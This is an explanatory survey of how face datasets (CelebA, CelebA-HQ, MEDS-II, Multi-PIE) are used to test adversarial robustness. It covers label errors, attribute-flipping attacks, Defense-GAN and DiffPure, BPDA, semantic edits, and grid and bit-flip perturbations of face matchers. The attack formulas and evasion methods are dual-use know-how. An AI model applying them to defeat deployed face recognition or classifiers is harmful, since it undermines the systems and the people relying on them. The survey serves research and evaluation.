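LFW tests only whether a model can match faces. With CelebA's 40 attribute labels, researchers can also test whether an attacker can make a model describe a face wrongly. CelebA has 15 times as many pictures as LFW, enough to train generative models that produce or edit faces. Researchers have used these models to defend and to attack classifiers. CelebA's main weakness is that many of its labels are wrong.

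### Forty attributes for each face

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) chose CelebA's pictures from an earlier collection, CelebFaces. A professional labelling company assigned the attributes and marked five points on each face. Each picture also has a number identifying the person, so CelebA can test verification too. The company labelled LFW with the same attributes. The resulting dataset, LFWA, allows attribute tests on LFW pictures, but it is far smaller than CelebA and researchers use it less.

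The official split assigns each identity to only one part. The training part has about 8,000 people and 162,770 pictures, and the validation and test parts each have about 1,000 people and just under 20,000 pictures. The identity labels contain some errors. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) mention a version with cleaned identities that keeps 197,477 of the 202,599 pictures. They checked 100 people in that version and found a few more errors.

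Many CelebA attributes are rare. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Facial Attributes* that a program that always gives the more common answer for each attribute would be right 80% of the time on average. No attack can change such a program's answers, so its robust accuracy would also be 80%. A robustness score for one attribute therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test pictures have that attribute.

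CelebA-HQ is a subset of 30,000 CelebA pictures at 1024 × 1024 pixels, which Karras and colleagues published in 2018 for training image generators. They used neural networks to clean up and enlarge the originals, so some of the fine detail was computed rather than photographed. The attribute labels come from CelebA.

### How many labels are wrong?

Liu and colleagues do not say how the company decided what counts as a big nose or an oval face. To test agreement on such labels, Wu and colleagues had two people label the same 1,000 pictures independently. The two agreed on at least 95% of the pictures for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about half the time on high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces, as they would have if they had chosen labels at random.

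Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs in CelebA in which the same photograph of a face appears twice, for example with different brightness. Every attribute had conflicting labels on some of these pairs, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) reports conflicting labels between different pictures of the same person in the test set. Some of these reflect real differences, since a mouth can be open in one picture and closed in another, but conflicting labels for "male" are harder to explain.

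Wu and colleagues then checked at least 500 pictures with each label for the 12 attributes that people can agree on. The table shows seven of these attributes.

| Attribute | Disagreements between two people on 1,000 pictures | Wrong among "yes" labels | Wrong among "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
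| No beard | 34 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Bald | 18 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Wearing necklace | 49 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 57.4% | 1.0% |

Some of these errors come from cropping. The company may have seen a necklace in the full photograph that is outside the cropped face, and Wu and colleagues count only what the crop shows. Cropping can't explain the errors for baldness or beards. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) checked a smaller random sample of 100 pictures and found 15 mislabelled, which would mean about 30,000 in all of CelebA. With so few pictures checked, the true share could be from roughly 9% to 23%.

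Wrong labels can change a model's measured accuracy a lot. Wu and colleagues trained four networks on the original "mouth slightly open" labels, and these scored about 94% on the original test labels. Networks trained the same way scored 85% to 86% on corrected test labels. The networks had learned the company's labeling errors along with the attribute. Correcting the training labels as well raised accuracy to just over 95%.

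How much wrong labels affect a robustness score depends on how the researcher counts. Suppose a model describes 1,000 faces correctly, 100 of the labels are wrong, and an attacker can flip 30% of the model's answers. True robust accuracy is 70%, but the researcher reports 63%, because the 100 mislabelled pictures count as errors before the attack begins and the attack flips 270 of the other 900. Counting attack success only over answers marked correct gives the right rate, 270 out of 900, or 30%. This method fails if the model has learned the wrong labels. For example, if a model has learned to call a slightly open mouth closed, an attack that makes it answer "open" corrects the model, but the researcher counts this as a success for the attacker.

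### Flipping one attribute at a time

Rozsa and colleagues attacked two kinds of attribute classifier. One consisted of 40 separate networks, each trained for one attribute. The other, called MOON, was a single network that predicts all 40. A positive score means that the attribute is present and a negative one that it is absent. Their attack, the fast flipping attribute method, pushes the chosen score towards zero, where the answer changes:

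x′ = x − ε · ∇ₓ ½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) holds the network's scores, and t is a copy of them with the chosen attribute's score set to zero. Because t leaves the other scores unchanged, the attacker tries not to disturb the other 39 answers. The attack uses the network's own output instead of a correct label. In the quick version, the attacker computes one direction, doubles the step until the answer flips, and then searches backwards for the smallest step that works. The slower, iterative version recomputes the direction after each small step.

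Rozsa and colleagues set no pixel budget. They counted a flip only if the altered picture scored at least 0.95 on a measure that aligns two pictures and compares their local structure, with 1 meaning identical. Their rates therefore can't be set beside the changes in grey levels that Yang and colleagues measured on LFW. They attacked all 40 attributes on 1,000 pictures, with these results for the iterative attacks:

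| Networks | Attack | Correct answers flipped | Wrong answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate networks | Fast gradient sign, repeated | 40.5% | 70.1% |
| 40 separate networks | Fast flipping attribute | 59.7% | 75.3% |
| 40 separate networks, trained with softmax loss | Fast flipping attribute | 78.4% | 90.7% |
| MOON | Fast flipping attribute | 73.8% | 94.6% |

MOON had a slightly lower average error than the separate networks (9.06% versus 9.20%) but was easier to attack. Training the separate networks for longer did not make them more robust.

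Rozsa and colleagues could flip "big nose" and "young" on most pictures when they attacked the separate networks, but they could not flip "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace" on any. The gradients of some of these networks were probably of little use to the attack, since the same method flipped almost every attribute on MOON. The failures therefore don't show that wavy hair is a robust attribute.

The attacks on MOON also show which attributes the network links. More than 70% of the pictures altered to flip "goatee", "mustache" or "sideburns" also flipped "no beard". More than half of those altered for "chubby", "double chin" or "young" also changed the answer for "attractive". This was rarer between the separate networks, where 26% of the pictures altered for "goatee" also flipped "no beard". An attacker who wants to change one answer on a combined network may therefore change a related one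 too, which could reveal the attack or give the attacker a second changed answer without extra effort.

The pictures came from the training set, so the rates may be different on new faces. The last column needs more caution. Rozsa and colleagues call a misclassified picture a "natural adversarial" image if a tiny change corrects the answer. An earlier version of the work, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), reports that nearly 73% of the misclassified training pictures were of this kind. Wu and colleagues later found label errors, so in some of these cases the network was probably right and the tiny change made its answer wrong.

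### Defense-GAN: replacing the picture before classifying it

A large set of aligned faces also makes a different kind of defence possible. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces each incoming picture with the most similar one that a generator can produce. The generator is one of two networks trained against each other in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z), while the other network tries to distinguish such images from real ones. Because the generator has learned only from unaltered images, Samangouei and colleagues expect it to reproduce a face but not the adversarial noise added to it.

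To classify a picture x, Defense-GAN does the following:

1. It starts from R random lists z.
2. It improves each list with L steps of gradient descent, to minimise ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. It keeps the list z* with the smallest remaining difference.
4. It gives G(z*) to the classifier instead of x.

On MNIST with 100 steps, raising the number of starting points from 1 to 10 increased accuracy under a black-box attack from 53% to 90%, because a single search often gets stuck on a poor match. More steps help only up to a point. With 10 starting points, accuracy under attack fell from 93% at 400 steps to 91% at 1,600, because a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise too.

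Samangouei and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in the same format) and on CelebA, where the classifier labelled faces as male or female. They cropped the faces and reduced them to 64 × 64 pixels. The table shows the results for one of their classifiers under the fast gradient sign method, with an ε of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. The black-box column shows results for two substitute models.

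| Dataset | No attack, no defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, Defense-GAN | Black-box, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 91.4% and 93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.4% | 10.2% | 87.9% | 47.9% and 58.6% |
| CelebA, male or female | 96.5% | 8.7% | 92.6% | Not reported |

A stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner's, lowered the four classifiers' accuracy on CelebA further, to between 74.7% and 82.1%, compared with 4% to 7% without a defence. Samangouei and colleagues used only two starting points on CelebA, so more computation might have raised accuracy with the defence.

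The last two columns show that the black-box attack did far more damage than the white-box attack on Fashion-MNIST. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage, because an attacker with full knowledge of the system can always ignore that knowledge and use the black-box method. The white-box attack probably wasn't working properly. It requires computing a gradient backwards through all 200 steps of the search, and Samangouei and colleagues name this difficulty as a strength of the defence. A gradient that is hard to compute stops a particular attack, but the misleading pictures may still exist.

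### Later attacks on Defense-GAN

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made that case in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They first searched the images that the generator can produce for ones that fool the classifier, and found them for every digit they tried. The average change was 1.46 times the change needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unaltered, and the classifier would get it wrong. The actual search is imperfect and returns a slightly different image, and that difference often undid the attack.

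Their second attack worked on the real system. They ran the defence as usual to get the classifier's answer, but computed the gradient as if the search had returned the picture unchanged. If P is the whole search and f the classifier, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(P(x)) ≈ ∇ f evaluated at P(x)

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is reasonable because P(x) is meant to resemble x. It lowered accuracy on MNIST to 55%. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that BPDA lowered a defence's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 26.6%, compared with 85.2% under ordinary projected gradient descent.

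Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, which they revised in 2019, finished the job on MNIST. They search over the generator's input z for an image that is close to the original digit and stays misleading when they add random noise to it:

maximise the average over noise τ of L(C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

C is the classifier, y the correct label and σ the strength of the noise, which stands in for small errors in the defence's own search. Accuracy fell to 3% with Athalye and colleagues' Defense-GAN settings and to 5% with the original ones. The limit is large, though. Multiplying 0.0051 by the 784 pixels gives an L2 budget of 4.0, and Athalye and colleagues needed only 1.45 on average to fool an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN may still offer some protection against smaller changes.

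The evidence on faces is weaker. Jalal and colleagues also attacked a CelebA gender classifier protected by a projection defence much like Defense-GAN, and report 0% accuracy. But their attack generates pairs of nearly identical faces that the classifier labels differently. When they ran the faces through the complete system, including its search for the closest generated face, the classifier gave both faces in every pair the same label. The 0% therefore shows what would happen if the search were perfect. The more practical problem for a user is that the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered faces from 97% to 84%.

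### Diffusion models and the eyeglasses problem

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have since replaced GANs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls them a natural choice for this kind of defence because they generate the best images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds enough random noise to the picture to mask the adversarial change, then uses a diffusion model to remove both.

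The CelebA-HQ tests used the BPDA attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and averaged the gradient over many runs because the defence is random. On the eyeglasses attribute, accuracy under attack was 10.8% for a GAN defence that searches for the closest image, as Defense-GAN does. It was 75.0% for a GAN defence that computes the latent vector z directly with an extra network, and 90.6% for DiffPure. On the smiling attribute, DiffPure's accuracy was only 59.1%.

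Interpreting these two numbers requires knowing how common each attribute is. In the duplicate pairs that Wu and colleagues collected from CelebA, about 5% of the pictures are labelled as having eyeglasses and half are labelled as smiling. If the test pictures are similar, a program that always answers "no eyeglasses" would score about 95% under any attack, more than DiffPure. A program that always gives the same answer on smiling would score about 50%, about 9 points less than DiffPure. The ranking of the defences may well be right, but 90.6% is a poor measure of how much DiffPure protects a face classifier.

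Stronger attacks than BPDA also exist. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy against BPDA but 70.6% against AutoAttack, with the same classifier, budget and amount of noise. The CelebA-HQ figures include no second attack for comparison. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined how researchers evaluate these defences and recommended a more reliable procedure, so scores from before 2023 deserve particular caution.

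### Edits that no pixel budget describes

An attacker who controls the face, and not just the pixels, can change something that everybody notices. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a generative model that takes a face and a list of attribute settings, and they search over the settings instead of the pixels:

choose a′ to maximise L(C(G(x, a′)), y)

Here a′ is the new list of settings, such as more beard or darker hair, G(x, a′) is the edited face, and C is a yes-or-no face classifier. They found edits that look natural and still fool the classifier. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to face recognition. It reports high success rates for both white-box and black-box attacks in which the edited face has to match a specific other person, and the existing defences tested did not stop these attacks.

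Norms are of little help in deciding which edits to allow. Adding dark glasses that cover 5% of a 178 × 218 pixel CelebA picture changes about 1,900 pixels, many of them by 100 grey levels or more, which is over twelve times the usual L∞ limit of 8, but the person is still recognizable. A limit high enough to allow the glasses would also let an attacker add enough noise to hide the face.

Without a perturbation budget, something else has to ensure that an edit doesn't change the correct answer. Adding glasses shouldn't affect whether a classifier labels a face male, so a changed label is a real failure. But if an edit makes a face look older and the classifier stops labeling it "young", the new answer is correct. Many of CelebA's 40 attributes overlap in this way, and an editing model trained on its labels also learns their errors. People therefore need to check the edited faces, because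 otherwise the attack's success rate may count correct answers as failures.

High accuracy on the edited faces of LFW-V is weak evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who can try many hairstyles and keep one that fools it.

### Altering photos to protect the people in them

In another group of tests on CelebA-HQ, the "attacker" is someone who wants to post a photo without being identified by a face recognition system. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022) introduced AMT-GAN, which copies the makeup from any reference picture onto the user's face and adjusts it to mislead recognition models. Because the change looks like ordinary makeup, it can be larger than hidden noise. The tool has to work without access to the target system, and the tests covered both public models and commercial services. Here, a high attack success rate means that the tool protects the user.

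Such tests often give each photo a target identity and count the photo as protected once a system matches it to that target. This is impersonation, and it doesn't guarantee that the system fails to recognise the user. In the earlier example with embeddings of two numbers, Ben altered a picture until its squared distance from Anna's was 0.8, but its squared distance from his own was only 0.4. With a threshold of 1.4, the system accepts the altered picture as both Anna and Ben. The test would count the photo as protected, although a search for Ben would still find it.

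The score also depends on the operating point, the false accept rate at which the tester sets the threshold. If the tester chooses a stricter threshold of 0.7, the altered picture no longer matches Anna and the tool fails on that photo. For dodging, a stricter threshold makes protection easier. Protection rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if they share the threshold, the target people and the recognition models. A user would learn more from the share of altered photos that no longer match their own photos.

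### Generators tested on familiar faces

Defense-GAN trains its generator on the same pictures as the classifier it protects, then tests both on the rest of CelebA. The official split ensures that the people in the test set are new, but their pictures are also aligned celebrity photographs, mostly by professionals. A generator trained on 160,000 of these should reproduce another one fairly well. It could do much worse on a badly lit snapshot, because it would replace the face with the closest celebrity-style portrait it can make.

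The experiments on images other than faces suggest that this objection is serious. With the same settings, Defense-GAN kept over 91% accuracy on MNIST but at most 59% on Fashion-MNIST in the black-box tests above. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the attack, since even people find some of the clothes hard to recognise at an ε of 0.3. They also accept that a poorly trained generator lowers accuracy on both clean and altered images. In the tests by Jalal and colleagues, the drop from 97% to 84% on clean CelebA faces occurred on the kind of picture that the generator should reproduce best.

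A fairer test would use faces from another source. When Liu and colleagues built CelebA, they had a suitable set of 3,876 pictures that ordinary people took with their phones, but they used it only to check whether their system could find the faces. AMT-GAN was tested on several datasets, so the evidence for it is broader in this respect.

All the pictures in CelebA-HQ come from CelebA, so a generator trained on the whole of CelebA has already been trained on any CelebA-HQ photographs used to test it. Researchers can avoid this by applying CelebA's official split to CelebA-HQ. They should also remove duplicates from verification tests, since two copies of one photograph are far easier to match than two different pictures of the same person.

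## What do the police photographs of MEDS-II and the studio photographs of Multi-PIE add?

In LFW and CelebA, pose, light and expression are uncontrolled. MEDS-II contains police photographs, which working face recognition systems often have to match. Multi-PIE contains studio photographs, and a tester knows the camera, light and expression for each one. Few robustness studies have used either dataset. In the main recognition tests on MEDS-II, a few black lines across a picture caused many false rejections, but the published figures combine two effects that need separating.

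### Photographs from repeated arrests

Police photographs are hard for researchers to get. Developers can submit algorithms to NIST for testing on mugshots, visa photographs and border photographs, but according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) those images are not public. MEDS-II is a small exception that NIST offers through its dataset request website. The usual count of 1,309 images of 518 people includes the first release, MEDS-I. Founds and colleagues count 711 images of 380 people in MEDS-I and 598 images of another 138 people in the second release.

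The pictures come from 1,217 police records, each made during one encounter with a person. Every record starts with a picture taken from the front or nearly so. Another 72 pictures are second images and 20 are third images, usually in profile. Reviewers at MITRE sorted all of them by how far the head is turned:

- 858 are frontal, within 15 degrees of facing the camera.
- 361 are near frontal, turned by 15 to 45 degrees.
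- 6 are near profile, turned by 45 to 60 degrees.
- 85 are profile, turned by more than 60 degrees.

These counts add up to 1,310, so one of them is probably off by one.

The police photographs in MEDS-II are less uniform than their purpose suggests. One has more than five megapixels, far above the usual 0.3. Framing varies, and some pictures cut off part of the face. Founds and colleagues used a program designed for passport-style photographs to mark 68 points on each face. Its output was acceptable for 79% of the images, and people had to correct another 19% by hand. Poor light, extreme expressions and beards caused many of the errors.

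Pictures of the same person can also be taken years apart. Among people with several encounters, the first and last were less than a year apart for 47%, one to five years apart for 49%, and more than five years apart for 4%. A genuine pair may therefore score close to the match threshold before an attacker changes anything.

### A few people supply most of the pairs

Founds and colleagues count 2,208 match pairs, their term for genuine pairs, among the 1,219 frontal and near-frontal images. A person with n images has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of images.

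| Frontal or near-frontal images per person | People | Match pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 124 | 124 | 6% |
| 3 to 5 | 84 | 423 | 19% |
| 6 to 9 | 34 | 765 | 35% |
| 10 to 18 | 14 | 896 | 41% |

Half of the people supply no genuine pairs, and 14 people supply 41% of them. One person with 18 images accounts for 153 pairs, more than the 124 people with two images combined. If a system failed on every picture of that person, its genuine accept rate (GAR) would fall by 6.9 percentage points, while failing on someone with two images would lower it by less than 0.05 points. A tester can avoid this imbalance by computing the GAR for each person and then averaging over people, so that all 256 people with at least one pair count equally.

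Impostor errors can cluster in the same way. Founds and colleagues compared everyone in the dataset using PittPatt, a commercial face recognition program, with the threshold set for a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.001%. They list 12 false matches, which came from three pairs of African-American men. Five of the 12 involved the same two men.

By contrast, impostor pairs are plentiful. The 858 frontal images form 367,653 pairs, of which at most 2,208 are genuine. At a FAR of 1%, a system would accept over 3,600 impostor pairs, more than all the genuine pairs in the set. That rate is useful for comparing models, but a police search at that rate would return more wrong matches than right ones.

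### Multi-PIE: changing one thing at a time

Gross and colleagues photographed people for Multi-PIE in up to four sessions over about half a year. Between 203 and 249 people attended each session, 264 came at least twice, and 129 came to all four. Thirteen cameras stood at head height, 15 degrees apart, in a half circle from one profile to the other. Two more pointed down from above, like surveillance cameras.

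In each sequence the person held one expression while every camera took 20 pictures within 0.7 seconds. The first and last used only the room lights, and each of the other 18 used a different flash. This gives the 19 lighting conditions that CMU lists. The 15 cameras took 300 pictures per sequence, and people hardly moved in so short a time. Each session had two or three sequences:

| Session | People | Expressions, one sequence each |
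|---|---|---|
| 1 | 249 | Neutral, smile |
| 2 | 203 | Neutral, surprise, squint |
| 3 | 230 | Neutral, smile, disgust |
| 4 | 239 | Neutral, scream, neutral again |

Together these make 2,514 sequences, or 754,200 images. The other 1,170 of the 755,370 images are high-resolution portraits, one of each person per session, plus a smiling one in the first session.

Tests by Gross and colleagues show how much these conditions matter even without an attack. They used two older recognition methods on frontal pictures and measured how often the closest match was the right person. One method, principal component analysis (PCA), correctly matched faces with a changed expression in 79.6% of cases when both pictures came from the same session, and in 59.1% when they were one session apart. When both light and expression changed within a session, PCA was right in only 13.7% of cases for screaming faces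 and 21.1% for squinting ones. Modern networks handle these changes far better, but pose and light still affect how close a genuine pair is to the threshold.

On any dataset, a tester can find the total effect of an attack by comparing scores for the same pairs before and after it. With Multi-PIE, the tester can also find out how that effect depends on the conditions. For each condition c, such as one camera with one flash, the tester computes

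effect(c) = GAR before the attack, under c − GAR after the attack, under c

with the same threshold and people throughout. If the effect is larger for the camera at 45 degrees than for the frontal camera, with the light and expression unchanged, then pose is the likely reason. LFW can't support this conclusion, because its side views also differ from its frontal views in who they show and how the scene is lit.

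Suppose the threshold is a squared distance of 1.4. Two frontal pictures of Anna are 0.4 apart, and a frontal picture and one from 45 degrees are 1.0 apart. A dodging attack has to add 1.0 to the first distance but only 0.4 to the second, because turning the head has already added 0.6. A tester could use Multi-PIE to measure how much each of the 15 cameras and 19 lighting conditions adds to the distance. The two pictures without flash in each sequence also provide a control, since any difference between their scores comes from camera noise or tiny movements.

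Because Multi-PIE has only 337 people and one fixed background, results on it are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on the street. The dataset is better suited to finding out why an attack works on some pictures and fails on others.

Robustness researchers have hardly used this design. Vakhshiteh and colleagues name LFW, CASIA-WebFace, MegaFace, VGGFace2 and CelebA as the datasets used most for attacks on face recognition. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, include neither MEDS-II nor Multi-PIE among 11 common verification datasets. Of the 11 defences they compare, six were tested on faces, two of them using MEDS-II and one using Multi-PIE.

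The lack of control is one reason Yang and colleagues left attacks with visible patches out of RobFR. A patch's position, shape and scale matter so much that they considered a fair comparison hard to guarantee on large sets of faces with varied poses, expressions and lighting. Multi-PIE would let a tester put the same patch on the same face under each condition in turn.

### Grids, flipped bits and hidden faces

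Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, used MEDS-II to test whether an attacker needs gradients at all. They altered pictures in five simple ways, none of which requires knowledge of the target model. Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition*, extended the work and gave the exact settings for the first two:

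- **Grids.** They picked points along the top and left edges of the picture and joined each to a point on the opposite edge with a black line one pixel wide. Each picture got between 4 and 10 lines.
- **Flipped bits.** A computer stores each grey level as eight binary digits. They flipped the first digit in 3% of the pixels, the second in 5% and the third in 10%, choosing the pixels at random.
- **Hidden forehead and brows.** They covered this region with a mask.
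- **Hidden eyes.** They drew a black band across the whole picture at eye level.
- **Beard-like mask.** They covered parts of the lower face.

The changes are much larger than those in most gradient attacks. Flipping the first bit changes a pixel by 128 grey levels, the second by 64 and the third by 32. The flips affect at most 18% of the pixels, but they amount to about 28 grey levels on the L2 scale that Yang and colleagues use, compared with the median of 0.83 needed to dodge ArcFace on LFW. Grids and flipped bits are therefore closer to the accidental damage in LFW-C than to adversarial examples computed against a model, although Goswami and colleagues call them adversarial.

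They tested five matchers without retraining them. OpenFace is a public version of FaceNet. VGG-Face was trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people, and LightCNN on pictures of 99,891 people. L-CSSE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, with identity labels added to the training. The fifth was a commercial product that does not use deep learning.

On MEDS-II, Goswami and colleagues compared each of the 858 frontal images with every other. They also tested on the Point and Shoot Challenge (PaSC), using 4,688 frontal images of 293 people in two sets of 2,344, and compared each image in one set with every image in the other. The PaSC images are of lower quality, and all four deep networks do worse on them even before the images are altered.

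In each test they altered a random half of the images, computed all the scores again and reported the GAR at a FAR of 1%. These are the results from 2018:

| Dataset | Matcher | Unaltered | Grids | Flipped bits | Forehead and brows hidden | Eyes hidden | Beard-like mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-II | Commercial | 24.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| MEDS-II | OpenFace | 66.7% | 49.5% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 16.4% | 48.2% |
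| MEDS-II | VGG-Face | 78.4% | 50.3% | 45.0% | 25.7% | 10.9% | 47.7% |
| MEDS-II | LightCNN | 89.3% | 80.1% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 26.7% | 70.7% |
| MEDS-II | L-CSSE | 89.1% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 55.8% | 27.3% | 70.5% |
| PaSC | Commercial | 40.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| PaSC | OpenFace | 39.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 14.9% | 6.5% | 22.6% |
| PaSC | VGG-Face | 54.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 24.0% |
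| PaSC | LightCNN | 60.1% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 24.4% | 38.1% |
| PaSC | L-CSSE | 61.2% | 43.1% | 36.9% | 29.4% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Grids lowered GAR far more on PaSC than on MEDS-II. VGG-Face's GAR fell from 78.4% to 50.3% on MEDS-II and from 54.3% to 3.2% on PaSC. On MEDS-II, hiding the eyes lowered GAR the most for every matcher. On PaSC, flipping bits lowered VGG-Face's GAR more than hiding the eyes did, and hiding the forehead lowered L-CSSE's GAR the most.

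The results suggest that deep networks differ widely in robustness, with VGG-Face and OpenFace much more fragile than LightCNN and L-CSSE. This conclusion is better supported than Goswami and colleagues' claim that deep networks lose more performance than the commercial matcher, except when part of the face is hidden. Their claim is mostly true in percentage points, but the commercial matcher's GAR was only 24.1% to begin with, so it could not fall by many points. Under grids on MEDS-II, the commercial matcher kept 87% of its original GAR, while LightCNN kept 90% and L-CSSE 92%. Even OpenFace, the weakest of the deep networks here, accepted more than twice as many genuine pairs as the commercial matcher on the same altered set.

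In a complete system, many altered pictures would not reach the matcher because the face detector would miss the face. When Goswami and colleagues ran the Viola-Jones detector on the altered pictures, it found a face in only about 60% of them.

### How can a quarter of the pairs disappear?

Because only half of the images are altered, the figures in the table understate the damage to an altered picture. About a quarter of all pairs have no altered image, half have one and a quarter have two. The overall rate is therefore

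GAR = ¼ G₀ + ½ G₁ + ¼ G₂

where G₀, G₁ and G₂ are the genuine accept rates for pairs with zero, one and two altered images. The untouched pairs have the same scores as before. If the threshold also stayed the same, G₀ would equal the original GAR, and the overall rate could hardly fall below a quarter of it. For VGG-Face on PaSC, that quarter is 13.6%, yet the reported rate under grids is 3.2%.

The likely explanation, inferred from the figures, is a stricter threshold. Goswami and colleagues report each result at a FAR of 1%, so every altered set has its own threshold. Black lines across the faces of two different people may make the network score them as more similar. If so, more impostor pairs would pass at the old threshold, and the new one has to be stricter to bring the FAR back to 1%. A stricter threshold also rejects unaltered genuine pairs. With 3.2% of genuine pairs accepted overall,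 the system can have accepted at most 12.8% of the unaltered ones, down from 54.3%.

A few false matches are enough to move the threshold. Pairs with two altered images make up a quarter of all impostor pairs, so if 4% of them score as matches, they account for the whole 1% that the FAR allows.

The same pattern appears elsewhere in the table. Nine of the 50 altered results are below a quarter of the original rate, three on MEDS-II and six on PaSC. One of the nine, OpenFace with hidden eyes on MEDS-II, is below that cutoff by so little (16.4% against 16.7%) that the difference could be chance. The commercial matcher's 0.0% with hidden eyes may also reflect how the test counted pictures that the matcher could not process.

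With a fixed threshold, the system under this attack would probably accept more genuine pairs than the table shows, but also more than 1% of impostor pairs. The table combines the resulting false rejections and false matches into a lower GAR. Reporting both error rates at the original threshold would separate them.

The test also alters stored pictures as often as new ones, but an attacker usually controls only one of the two. G₁ at a fixed threshold would therefore be the most useful figure, but the table allows only a rough estimate. If the threshold had stayed the same on MEDS-II, VGG-Face's 50.3% under grids would mean it accepted about 41% of genuine pairs with at least one altered image, compared with 78.4% before alteration.

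### Two starting points for VGG-Face

The published results differ on how well VGG-Face does on unaltered pictures. The 2018 table gives 78.4% on MEDS-II and 54.3% on PaSC. The 2019 recognition table gives 60.1% and 31.2%, but a later table in the same article gives the 2018 figures again. The rates on altered pictures are the same in the 2018 table and the 2019 recognition table.

This also explains why the 2018 text puts VGG-Face's fall under grids on PaSC at 28.1 points, when the 2018 table implies 51.1. In 2019, Goswami and colleagues describe the PaSC result as a fall from 31.2% to 3.2%, or 28.0 points, which suggests that the earlier text used the lower starting point too. A mix-up between datasets is also possible, because the fall on MEDS-II is exactly 28.1 points, but the 2019 figures make that less likely. The 2018 text also says that the deep networks start at 60% to 89% on MEDS-II,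 although the lowest rate in its table is OpenFace's 66.7%.

| VGG-Face under grids | Fall on MEDS-II | Fall on PaSC |
|---|---|---|
| From the higher starting points (78.4% and 54.3%) | 28.1 points | 51.1 points |
| From the lower starting points (60.1% and 31.2%) | 9.8 points | 28.0 points |

PaSC shows the larger fall either way, but the size of the effect on MEDS-II is uncertain by a factor of almost three. The argument about the threshold still holds, because a quarter of 31.2% is 7.8%, which is more than 3.2%.

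### Do better pictures protect a system?

Goswami and colleagues suggest that attacks do less harm on MEDS-II because its pictures are of better quality. In 2019 they tested this by shrinking the images before altering them. As the resolution fell, the attack left a smaller share of the pre-attack GAR.

For grids, the reason may be that a line one pixel wide covers a larger share of a small picture. Ten such lines drawn across a 100-by-100-pixel picture cover up to 10% of it, but only 2.5% of a 400-by-400-pixel one. If the network then shrinks the larger picture to its own input size, each black line blends with the pixels around it and turns grey.

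The 2019 study also used four attacks with changes that people can hardly see. One was DeepFool, which moves an image in small steps towards the nearest point where a classifier's output changes. On PaSC it lowered VGG-Face's GAR from 54.3% to 28.6%, while on MEDS-II the GAR went from 78.4% to 78.8%. This is weak evidence that police photographs resist attack, because Goswami and colleagues computed these changes using ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, and then applied them to faces. An attacker who targets the distance between two face embeddings can do much better, as the results on LFW show.

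Results on a third dataset, the Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge (MBGC), also complicate the explanation. MBGC has 34,729 still pictures of 570 people, and Goswami and colleagues used two compressed versions, of about 8 and 20 kilobytes per picture. With altered images, LightCNN's GAR fell from 86.9% to 75.4% on the smaller files and from 88.5% to 75.9% on the larger ones, compared with a fall from 89.3% to 41.6% on MEDS-II. Image quality can't be the only factor, because the heavier compression made little difference and GAR fell far more on MEDS-II than on MBGC.

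Multi-PIE could have helped to separate these factors, but the 2019 study has no recognition results on it. Goswami and colleagues used 50,248 frontal images from Multi-PIE only to train their methods for detecting and repairing altered pictures. The detector later misclassified some very bright or dark faces as altered, and Multi-PIE's 19 lighting conditions are well suited to studying this error.

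### Recent use

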